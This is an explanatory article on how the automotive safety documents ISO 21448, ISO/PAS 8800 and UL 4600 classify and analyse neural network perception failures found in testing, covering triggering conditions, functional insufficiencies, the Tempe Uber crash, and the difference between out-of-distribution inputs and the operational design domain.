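# How ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 treat neural network failures found by testing

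## The three safety documents and the failures they must deal with

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are documents on the safety of automated road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the first two, and UL, an American safety organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, publishes the third. Engineers use these documents to argue that a vehicle which steers and brakes by software is safe enough for the road. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, and testing regularly finds inputs for which a network gives the wrong answer.

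A test generator is a program that makes new driving scenes by altering recorded ones or rendering them from scratch. In an invented but ordinary case, it produces a residential street at dusk, wet from rain. Forty metres ahead, a person in a long grey poncho pushes a wheeled bin across the road. The pedestrian detector, a network that draws boxes around people in camera images, marks a parked van but does not detect the person.

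The safety team now has one picture that the network got wrong. If nothing like it could occur on a real road, the team may be able to dismiss it. Even if the scene is realistic, the radar might have detected the bin and stopped the car, and the remaining risk might be small enough to accept. Otherwise the team can change the system, watch for such cases in the vehicle and across the fleet, or keep the vehicle off streets like this one at dusk. Whatever the team chooses, it needs a reason that someone outside the team can check.

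### Trained networks and their data

In conventional software, engineers specify what the program must do, write code to match, and test the code against the specification. For example, a specification can require a warning light to come on below a certain tyre pressure, and a tester can check whether it does. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian, because no list of pixel values covers everyone who might step into a road. Instead, developers collect images, draw boxes around the people in them by hand, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, often many millions of them) until its boxes mostly match the human ones.

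The examples then serve largely as the specification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, illustrates this with a road-sign detector. The team in the example translates its safety requirements into requirements on data: the images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, each class of sign must have the same number of samples, and every feasible combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage must appear. The team starts with about 52,000 images in 43 classes, taken on German roads. Because the vehicle will drive in Britain, the team must remove signs that are not used there. Heavy rain is too rare in the collection, so the team adds synthetic samples. If nobody had listed rain as a condition, the gap would have remained, and reviewers could not have traced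 it to a line of code.

Every such collection has a training distribution, which is the range of inputs it covers and how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the network's training data. The poncho scene is OOD if the training images included almost nobody in loose rainwear behind a bin at dusk. Similarity is a matter of degree, and two ways of measuring it can give different results for the same image. An OOD input does not always cause a failure, and a network can also miss a person in a familiar scene. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers OOD data under its own heading, but in an informative annex, which offers guidance and sets no requirements.

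ISO 21448 defines the operational design domain (ODD), not to be confused with out-of-distribution (OOD), as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, and notes that "designed" here means "specified" (ISO, 2022). The conditions can concern place, time, surroundings or the vehicle itself, including its speed. For example, an ODD might cover mapped urban roads at up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain but not snow. The manufacturer specifies the ODD, whereas the training distribution depends on the data the developers collected, so an input can be unlike the training data and still be well within the ODD.

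### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Suppose the team examines the poncho scene again and finds that the camera and processor work properly and the software computes exactly what the trained network specifies. ISO 26262, the older standard for safety-related electronics in cars, is then little help. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It deals with random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a coding mistake. ISO 21448 explains in its introduction that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe, and a fault matters because it makes the system deviate from that functionality. In the poncho scene there was no such deviation, because the network produced the wrong result while working as built.

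The network could also have missed the same pedestrian because a memory error corrupted its weights, or because a programmer scaled images one way for training and another way in the vehicle. Either failure would fall under ISO 26262. Error-correcting memory would address the first, and a corrected line of code would fix the second, but neither would help a network that never learned to recognise people in ponchos. When testing finds a failure, an early and necessary step is therefore to rerun the scene on hardware and software known to work correctly.

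ISO 21448 covers what remains, which is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour although nothing is broken. ISO's example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the specification never mentioned, and its example of a performance limit is a sensor with limited range. The introduction names machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter, and the standard's table of hazard causes has a separate row for the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The poncho failure is not clearly one kind or the other, since the training data partly serve as the specification, but ISO 21448 covers both.

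ISO treats functional insufficiencies separately from systematic faults because the measures against them are different. It concedes that functional insufficiencies can also be read as systematic faults, and a badly trained network could be seen as simply a badly made one. But the practical reason for separating them is a good one, because a team can apply the usual defences against systematic faults (careful requirements, disciplined coding and thorough review) to a pedestrian detector and still ship one that misses the person with the bin.

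ISO calls a weakness a "functional insufficiency" only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition of the scene activates it. While that link is unproven, ISO adds the word "potential", so a weakness that the team has just found is only a potential functional insufficiency.

### What each document is for

ISO 21448 concerns the vehicle function, such as automated emergency braking or a motorway pilot. It applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings gained through complex sensors and processing. It covers driving automation from level 1, where the system assists with either steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without help. It excludes faults, cyberattacks and long-established functions such as airbags. The clauses follow the life of a product. A team specifies the function, identifies hazards, looks for weaknesses and the conditions that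 expose them, modifies the design, tests it against known and unknown scenarios, decides on release, and monitors the vehicles in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI element inside that function. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a step below a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

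ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, so the AI team and the vehicle-level team must exchange information about failures found by testing. The AI team can establish how often the detector misses figures in ponchos, and perhaps why. Such a miss is an output insufficiency, meaning a wrong or inadequate output, regardless of its effect on the vehicle. Only the vehicle-level team can work out how dangerous the miss is, because that depends on speed, braking distance and the other sensors. According to Hawkins, the AI team receives safety requirements from the vehicle-level analysis and must report back if the system does not fully meet them, or meets them only for part of its input space. In the road-sign example, the chosen model kept its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. The vehicle-level team needs to know about such a limit because it may have to compensate for it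 elsewhere.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases and has the widest scope of the three documents. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who led the drafting, described its aim in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* by saying, "We're not standardizing the product". UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. In the poncho example, "the vehicle avoids pedestrians in its ODD" would be a claim, the detector's test results would be part of the evidence, and the argument would have to show why the evidence supports the claim despite the failure found in testing.

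UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It excludes questions about a driver's vigilance or ability to take over, so a motorway assistant that needs an attentive driver falls under ISO 21448 but outside the main purpose of UL 4600. The safety case covers more than the car. It applies to what UL calls the "item", which includes infrastructure, services and support processes if safety relies on them. If the team responds to the poncho finding by promising to update the fleet within a week, it must also defend the update process in the safety case.

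A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), often appears alongside these. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete systems at levels 3 and 4, where the vehicle drives itself within limits, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and that UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 close the gap. This is too strong if it means that ISO 21448 doesn't apply to those levels, because the standard has covered levels 1 to 5 since 2022. It is fairer if it means that ISO 21448 covers too few kinds of problem, because the standard leaves faults to another standard, while the safety case for a driverless vehicle has to address both faults and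 insufficiencies in one argument.

### Editions and revisions

All the ISO documents are under revision. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, began as a Publicly Available Specification in 2019. The International Standard of June 2022 replaced it, widened the scope to all levels of automation and added a clause on the operation phase. ISO has since listed that edition for revision, and the second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its registered scope is worded identically to the 2022 scope. Committee drafts and ballots normally follow a working draft, so teams will keep using the 2022 text for some time.

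ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, published in December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Its successor looks more like a new series than a corrected edition. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to set out definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology, leaving methods such as machine learning to later parts. The vocabulary may also change, since the 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, while the registered scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors". A separate technical report on applying the 2024 document to automotive use cases has been in preparation since June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*,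 a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

ISO published ISO/TS 5083 on 29 April 2025, replacing a technical report from 2020, and registered a project to revise it on 1 December 2025. The first edition of UL 4600 came out in April 2020, the second on 15 March 2022, and the third, with examples from trucking, in March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's online store still listed the third edition as the most recent in June 2026. People who want to read UL 4600 without an account or a purchase often use the voting draft of December 2019, which UL (2019) released to the public for personal use. Most of the draft is identical to the first edition, but it lacks the changes made in later editions.

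### No pass mark for a network

None of these documents sets a number that a pedestrian detector must reach. ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, which states the level of risk below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable. The criterion can be qualitative or quantitative. The standard's examples use letters in place of figures, such as one accident per X km or no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. Its definition of unreasonable risk refers to "valid societal moral concepts", which tests do not measure. According to ISO/PAS 8800, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many applications and the state of the art moves so fast. UL (2020) stated when it launched UL 4600 that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk.

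So the team has to derive its own numbers. Hawkins starts from a permitted count of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving the figure. If the limit were one miss and the vehicle met 500 stop signs over that distance, the chance of missing any given sign would have to stay below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so Hawkins uses the frame rate, the decision logic and the braking distance to derive a requirement for the network. It must detect correctly in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres. Hawkins then combines this requirement with limits on false detections and position error into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the network finds the signs, avoids false alarms and places the boxes accurately.

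The miss rate per frame does not determine how often a detector misses a sign entirely, because failures in successive frames are not independent. Ten frames of one damaged sign in the same low sun closely resemble each other, and a network that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. If the failures were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion tries. But if the 95% requirement is read as an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, twenty-five times the rate of 1 in 500 assumed above. A pedestrian detector with an excellent average could likewise miss the person in the poncho in every frame until the car arrives.

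## What a triggering condition is

ISO 21448 calls the circumstance that brings out a system's weakness a triggering condition. A detector that misses the person in the poncho in every frame has a weakness, but it can cause harm only when the car meets a circumstance that brings it out. The car may drive for months before it encounters the right combination of coat, street and lighting. Once a team has found a triggering condition, it can ask how often the condition occurs on real roads and how the car responds.

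### From the scene to the injury

ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator for a subsequent system ...", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition is one step in a chain of cause and effect. The table below shows each step for the example of the wet street at dusk, where the car travels at 50 km/h and relies on its camera alone to detect pedestrians.

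| Link | Meaning | The wet street at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events in it | The car drives down the street and a person starts to cross with a wheeled bin |
| Triggering condition | The condition that activates a weakness | A loose grey poncho hides the outline of the body against a grey road |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness, in the specification or in performance | The detector rarely finds people without visible arms and legs |
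| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one element | No box around the person |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does wrong | The car does not brake |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm that this behaviour creates | A possible collision with a pedestrian |
| Harm | Injury to people | The car hits the person |

The functional insufficiency is always present in the car, while the triggering condition depends on the weather and the traffic. Other parts of the scenario affect whether the network's mistake leads to harm. If the person had been standing behind a fence, the network could have made the same mistake and the car would have passed harmlessly. Someone may also prevent the harm at the last moment, for instance if the pedestrian jumps back. ISO therefore treats the surrounding conditions, and the failure of anyone to regain control, as factors that contribute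 to harm but are not its source.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 keeps the definition of risk from ISO 26262 but changes the definition of a hazard to emphasise dangerous behaviour of the vehicle. ISO 26262 refers to "malfunctioning" behaviour of the item, while ISO 21448 refers to "hazardous" behaviour at the vehicle level. A missing bounding box is therefore not itself a hazard, because the detector's output alone cannot establish that the vehicle behaves hazardously.

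How ISO 21448 classifies a weakness in the detector also depends on the design of the car. If the car relies on a camera alone, the weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. In a car that also brakes on radar, the same weakness is a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in the radar. The same image can therefore lead to a crash in one car but not in another that uses the same network.

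A triggering condition can lead to a false detection as well as a miss. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. Insufficiencies can also occur outside camera networks. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the scheme to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and lists limited computing performance, radar range and steering capability as insufficiencies.

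Some triggering conditions look ordinary. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. In its example, the car is on a road that runs close beside a motorway and resembles one. The perception software mistakenly places the car on the motorway, the function offers to take over, and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit something, possibly causing severe injuries. Because the driver remains responsible, the function was rated "quality management" under ISO 26262, which carries no special safety requirements. A team that followed up test failures only in components with a higher rating would have missed this failure.

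### Specification gaps and performance limits

The formal names for the two kinds of functional insufficiency are "insufficiency of specification" (the specification gap) and "performance insufficiency" (the performance limit). ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, even if a company uses the word more narrowly. On that reading, the specification also includes the instructions to the people who draw boxes around pedestrians, and an instruction to skip anyone more than half hidden could be an insufficiency of specification.

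A clear real case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo driving itself at night with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that the sensors detected her in good time, with the radar first registering her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

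That last finding describes an insufficiency of specification. The requirements did not include her case, so neither a longer-range sensor nor a part that met its requirements more reliably would have filled the gap. The triggering condition was a person crossing mid-block, which happens every day in most cities. The unstable classification looks more like a performance insufficiency, but the rule that discarded her track each time the classification changed was a design decision, so even this failure involved both kinds of insufficiency.

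Besides hazardous behaviour, the ISO definitions cover the inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse, which the Tempe crash also illustrates. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a motorway assistant. The sleeping driver does not cause the car's mistake but cannot correct it. In Tempe the operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB named the failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber could review its operators' behaviour but rarely did. In ISO's terms, the death depended on two weaknesses, one in the driving software and one in the supervision of the operator.

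Both kinds of insufficiency appear in neural networks, and the training data make them hard to tell apart. The testing company UL gives the example of a training set that lacks a class of animal because the specification was incomplete. The animal on the road is then the triggering condition, and UL calls the weakness it reveals a specification insufficiency. The poncho case is also a specification insufficiency if the data requirements omitted loose rainwear. If the requirements included it and the training set has hundreds of examples, but the network still misses such people, the case is a performance insufficiency. Collecting more examples of people in ponchos would probably help in the first case but might do little in the second.

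### Candidates and established conditions

A failing test input shows that the network gave a wrong output, but not which feature of the scene caused it or whether the car would have behaved dangerously. ISO therefore calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone establishes that it can initiate the corresponding reaction. The poncho, the bin, the wet road and the dusk all start out as potential triggering conditions. ISO treats functional insufficiencies the same way, a rule that was already in its January 2021 draft.

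Before treating a candidate as a triggering condition, the team must show that it causes the wrong output and that the wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, interpret the causal evidence required by ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence from intervention, in which the team changes the condition and the outcome changes with it. They would not accept a list of image features that accompany failures, but they acknowledge that other readings would be more lenient. The strict reading seems right for the poncho, since ponchos and wet roads go together and a correlation alone would not show which one causes the failure. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, says that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

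A condition that activates the weakness is a triggering condition even if it arises only once in ten million kilometres. Its rarity affects the risk, which ISO defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the team assesses that separately. A team that removes the poncho from the list of candidates because "we will never see this on the road" is using an argument about risk to decide whether the poncho is a triggering condition, and the two questions need different evidence.

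The term changed between editions of ISO 21448, so older papers may use the earlier one. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), written under the 2019 edition, uses "triggering event" for a set of conditions that reveals an insufficiency. The 2022 edition uses "triggering condition" instead, and according to its ISO foreword, the committee reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model. The newer term fits better because the 2022 text defines an event as something that occurs at a point in time, such as a tree falling, while rain or dusk can last for hours.

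The published text also changed the description of an insufficiency of specification from "leading to" hazardous behaviour, as in the 2021 draft, to "contributing to" it. The broader wording can include weaknesses that cause harm only in combination, such as when a camera and a radar both miss the same person.

### Root causes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 starts its chain with a weakness that is already in the system. A team that has to repair a network will often find it more useful to know how the weakness got there. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this in clause 6.7, which sets out a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their safety impact.

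As Priyadershi and colleagues quote it, the chain resembles the one in ISO 21448, with two differences. First, an "AI triggering condition" can activate either a functional insufficiency or a fault. Second, the result is an AI error, which can spread from one AI component through the rest of the AI system. The chain therefore covers both a memory cell that corrupts the detector's weights and a training set without ponchos. The older documents split these causes, with ISO 26262 covering the first and ISO 21448 the second. Having one model for both is convenient because, when the detector fails, the team sees only a missing box and does not yet know which kind of cause is behind it.

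The chain also has more steps inside the AI system. If the detector misses the person, the tracker has no detections to link over time, and the software that predicts movements leaves the person out. An engineer who examines only the last step finds a faulty prediction and may retrain the wrong network. Priyadershi and colleagues cite the clause on root cause classes for this distinction between a cause and its symptom. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 has to detect faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, analyse their causes, and support measures against them, including changes to the dataset.

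A network makes far more errors than anyone can trace, so sorting them by safety impact helps decide which ones to trace. Missing a person in the lane and missing a person behind a fence may have the same root cause and count the same in the detector's score, but only the first error can make the car hit someone.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024), adds a "safety concern" to the start of the ISO 21448 chain, defined as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. The paper expands the nine concerns of the 2020 paper to fourteen and sorts them by whether they arise in the open world, the data, the network itself, or the way engineers analyse and evaluate it. The poncho could come under any of these headings. Nobody can specify every garment people wear in the rain, and the data collection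 may have missed wet evenings. The network may be too sensitive to a small change in outline, or the test set may have held too few people in ponchos for anyone to notice the problem.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that teams cannot simply treat the wrong output, because very different triggering conditions can lead to it and call for different remedies. In their examples, the same gap in training data may or may not lead to a hazard. If a network fails to recognise a kind of stop sign that was not in its training data, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car stops and no hazard follows. The line between a safety concern and a functional insufficiency is less clear in their scheme. They call "never trained on similar signs" a safety concern, but an engineer could just as well call it the functional insufficiency, and the label matters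 little as long as the team records the cause.

### Claims instead of conditions in UL 4600

UL 4600 covers the same failures but doesn't build its analysis around triggering conditions. In the safety case, the team has to identify hazards and argue that it has reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level. To keep the team from overlooking something, the standard attaches lists of prompts to its requirements, which are topics for the safety case to cover. The public voting draft of 2019 grades these prompts from mandatory down to recommended. A prompt about people crossing outside a crosswalk could have exposed the gap in Uber's design before the car was on the road.

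Under UL 4600, the poncho result counts against the claim that the vehicle avoids pedestrians in its ODD, and the team has to address it even if nobody knows whether the poncho or the bin caused the failure. Under ISO 21448, an unexplained failure can stay a candidate for a long time. The weakness of UL 4600 is that a team can narrow or reword a claim until the failure no longer contradicts it. The ISO chain partly guards against this because it ties the failure to a cause that remains in the car however the claim is worded.

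### How long the error lasts

This leaves open how many frames the detector has to miss. A single missing box is a wrong output, but the car may brake only a tenth of a second late and still stop safely. Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima consider this a gap in ISO 21448. They argue that its cause-and-effect model is too basic to specify hazardous errors, especially those of AI components, and that the standard recommends analysing the system architecture without giving a concrete method. Their refinement, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors over time. A hazardous error pattern defines which sequences are severe enough to cause hazardous behaviour.

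On the street at dusk, whether the car hits the person depends on how long the detector keeps missing them. If the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s² on the wet road, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The person is 40 metres away, so the car can travel 24 metres before it must brake, which takes 1.7 seconds. If the system needs 0.3 seconds to react, the detector has about 1.4 seconds to find the person. At ten frames a second, it can miss the person in fourteen frames in a row and the car will still stop in time. On a slicker road that allows only 4 m/s², that margin shrinks to about eight frames.

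The slicker road makes the pattern more dangerous without causing any misses. STEAM classifies conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect how hazardous behaviour leads to harm. The poncho's colour affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the outcome of a failure to brake, and the person's presence affects both. A triggering condition must affect the input, so friction cannot be one for a camera, although it still belongs in the analysis of severity. The colour remains a candidate, but it may not have caused the miss.

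A companion method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), works backwards from a hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as braking too late. The analyst specifies the behaviour, models the car and the street, and uses weakest-precondition reasoning to derive the broadest set of error patterns in each module that would produce it. Where an exact derivation is too difficult, the method uses a larger, conservative set. The result can serve as a requirement on the network that sets an upper limit on how often the pattern may occur. This is closer to what a safety team needs than an average score per frame, but it depends on the accuracy of the car and street models, which the analyst has to build for each scenario.

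### Four cases that strain the definition

Suppose the detector finds the person in the poncho, and the test generator then adds faint random noise to the pixels until the detector misses them. Nothing in the street has changed, so the "condition of a scenario" is hard to identify. ISO's definition of a scene helps, because a scene can include the state of the vehicle, even the failure of a part. Cameras amplify their signal in the dark, which produces noise. If the added noise resembles that noise, darkness is a reasonable candidate for the triggering condition.

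If the noise resembles that of a damaged sensor, the case belongs under ISO 26262. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental effects under ISO 21448. It allows for cases in between, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense, and says that miscalibration through ageing may fall under either standard.

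When a network fails on noise that no camera would produce, the team has no candidate triggering condition to look for on the road. The failure still suggests a potential functional insufficiency, because ISO 21448 lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour. Noise that changes from frame to frame may also cause only scattered misses, which would often be harmless in the STEAM view.

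An adversarial sticker is a pattern that someone has computed to make a network fail. Abrecht and colleagues use one as an example of a triggering condition. In their example, the sticker is near a stop sign, the network misses the sign, and the car may not stop. This example falls outside ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats and does not count use intended to cause harm as misuse. Security engineers would handle the attack under their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But the weakness that makes the attack possible is still in the network, and a peeling poster or some graffiti might trigger it without an attacker. It therefore makes sense to keep the weakness in the SOTIF analysis and test whether ordinary stickers have the same effect.

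Wrong labels can occur in the test set or the training set. For example, if an annotator marked a poncho on a coat stand as a person in the test set, the network was right to draw no box. There is no triggering condition, and the team should correct the test set. A wrong label in the training set is more serious. If annotators repeatedly failed to box people in ponchos, the network learned to treat these people as background. The poncho is then a triggering condition, and the labels are the root cause. Some engineers would call such labels a systematic fault and others an insufficiency, but the distinction matters less under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers both.

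The last case is a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the detector handles a poncho, a bin that hides someone's legs, and reflections on a wet road, alone or in pairs, but fails when all three occur together. The 2019 wording covered this easily because it defined a triggering event as a set of conditions. The 2022 definition refers to a single "specific condition", although ISO adds that several conditions can build up gradually and that one or more can activate an insufficiency. STEAM treats the whole combination as the triggering condition, which is safer because a team that lists the three separately will test each one, see the detector succeed, and cross all of them off. Testing combinations takes more work, since thirty conditions make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

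The combination also needs its own frequency estimate, because its conditions may not be independent. Suppose the road is wet in one pedestrian encounter in ten, a bin is present in one in 100, and a poncho in one in 500. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in one encounter in 500,000. But if people wear ponchos only when it is wet, one in 50 pedestrians on a wet road wears one, and the combination occurs in one encounter in 50,000, ten times as often.

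## Unlike the training data or outside the permitted conditions

A combination of conditions that occurs in one encounter in 50,000 may be missing from the training set. A team that discovers this after a failed test may conclude that the input was out of distribution, meaning unlike the developers' training data, or that it was outside the manufacturer's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the car is meant to handle. These conclusions are easy to confuse, and neither establishes whether the scene can happen.

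### Four sets of inputs

Four sets of inputs should be distinguished: those that resemble the training data, those that a test generator can produce, those that can occur in the world, and those that can occur inside the ODD. Every input that can occur inside the ODD can also occur in the world, but otherwise the sets only partly overlap.

An input that resembles the training data may still be impossible in real driving. Developers often mirror their images to get more examples from the same recordings, so a network built for German roads may learn from images of streets with left-hand traffic and reversed lettering. Those images are in distribution, although a car in Germany will not encounter such streets.

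The images a test generator can produce depend on how it works. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish three approaches. Some tools change the pixels of an existing picture and so stay close to it. Others use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images like its training images. A third group describes the content by adjustable parameters, such as the curves of a handwritten digit, and changes them to draw a new picture. A rendering tool with no rainwear in its library will never produce the person in the poncho. Pixel changes can also result in speckled streets that no driver will ever see.

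ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of what became ISO 34503, defines the "target operational domain" as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment. These may include conditions outside the ODD. For example, if a car is permitted to drive itself in rain but not in snow, and it serves a city where it snows every January, snow is part of the target operational domain but not of the ODD.

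An input can occur inside the ODD if it can arise while all the stated conditions hold. An ODD that includes pedestrians, dusk and rain therefore includes the person in the poncho, although it doesn't mention ponchos. ISO acknowledges in the same draft that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that happens in the target domain. A team could explicitly exclude ponchos, but that would help only if the car could recognise one in time, which the detector has already failed to do.

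### The input space of the AI component

The ODD describes roads and weather, but the detector receives pixels. The same street at dusk gives different images through a different lens, with a longer exposure or behind a dirty windscreen. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this difference in clause 9.5.3, titled "Refinement of the input space definition for AI safety lifecycle" in the August 2024 draft. It is part of the clause on deriving AI safety requirements, which comes before the clause on data. The input space can reasonably be read as all the inputs for which the component has to meet its requirements. On that reading, it starts from the ODD and adds whatever else affects the images, such as the camera and its mounting.

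A team that derives the input space from the ODD, and its data requirements from the input space, may notice that the dataset has no loose rainwear. If the team instead uses the dataset to define the input space, the poncho falls outside it and the detector has violated no requirement.

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report the view that defining a training set is the only way to fully specify a perception system. Engineers can then easily mistake that set for the limit of what the network has to handle.

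In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) worry that engineers rely too heavily on domains described in human terms. A network works on numbers, so the situations that are difficult for it may not be those, such as fog, that are difficult for people. Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. An ODD is unlikely to mention street art, though many city streets have some.

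Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find the domain in which it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The result would be useful information about the network but a poor definition of the input space, because it would reduce the requirement to whatever the network can already do.

### In or out of distribution, inside or outside the ODD

The table below combines the two distinctions for a system whose ODD is urban roads in rain but not snow, and whose training set includes some recordings bought from a snowy city.

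| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | A person in an ordinary coat uses a crossing on a dry afternoon | A person in an ordinary coat uses a crossing in snow, as in the bought recordings |
| **Out of distribution** | A person in a grey poncho pushes a bin across a wet street at dusk | A person on skis pulls a sledge along a snowed-in street |

Ordinary testing is good at finding failures in scenes that are common in the training data, such as dry afternoons. The test set usually comes from the same recordings as the training set, so it contains many of these scenes, and a detector that does badly on them scores poorly before anyone puts it in a car.

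The car should not drive itself in snow, even if its network was trained on snow. Failures in snow still matter, because snow can start mid-journey, and the car must then detect it and reach a safe stop. ISO therefore calls for fallback manoeuvres when a car leaves its ODD, and for tests outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there. These failures are worse if the training set contains no snow, because the software that should detect the snow may then fail at the same time as the pedestrian detector.

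The person in the poncho is most at risk. The street is within the ODD, so the car won't start a fallback manoeuvre for leaving it. The test set contains few such people or none, so missing them hardly changes the average score. A driverless car has nobody to step in, and in a car with a driver, the manufacturer has said that the system works in these conditions. This is why the cell "out of distribution but inside the ODD" matters most to SOTIF. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) followed the process in the 2019 edition of ISO 21448 and identified driving in environments unlike the training data as a major hazard.

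A failure is no less dangerous because the input was "out of distribution", though that may explain why the network failed. ISO 21448's definition of a functional insufficiency does not exempt unfamiliar inputs. If anything, a gap in the training data counts against the developers, since they chose the data.

The term "out of distribution" (OOD) is also less precise than it sounds. Researchers commonly evaluate OOD detectors by training a network on one dataset and treating a different dataset as out of distribution. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville question the practical relevance of such benchmarks and argue that the differences that matter are differences in meaning for a given context. Henriksson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and took their outliers from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. They did not expect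 any detector to separate the two fully, because the collections overlap.

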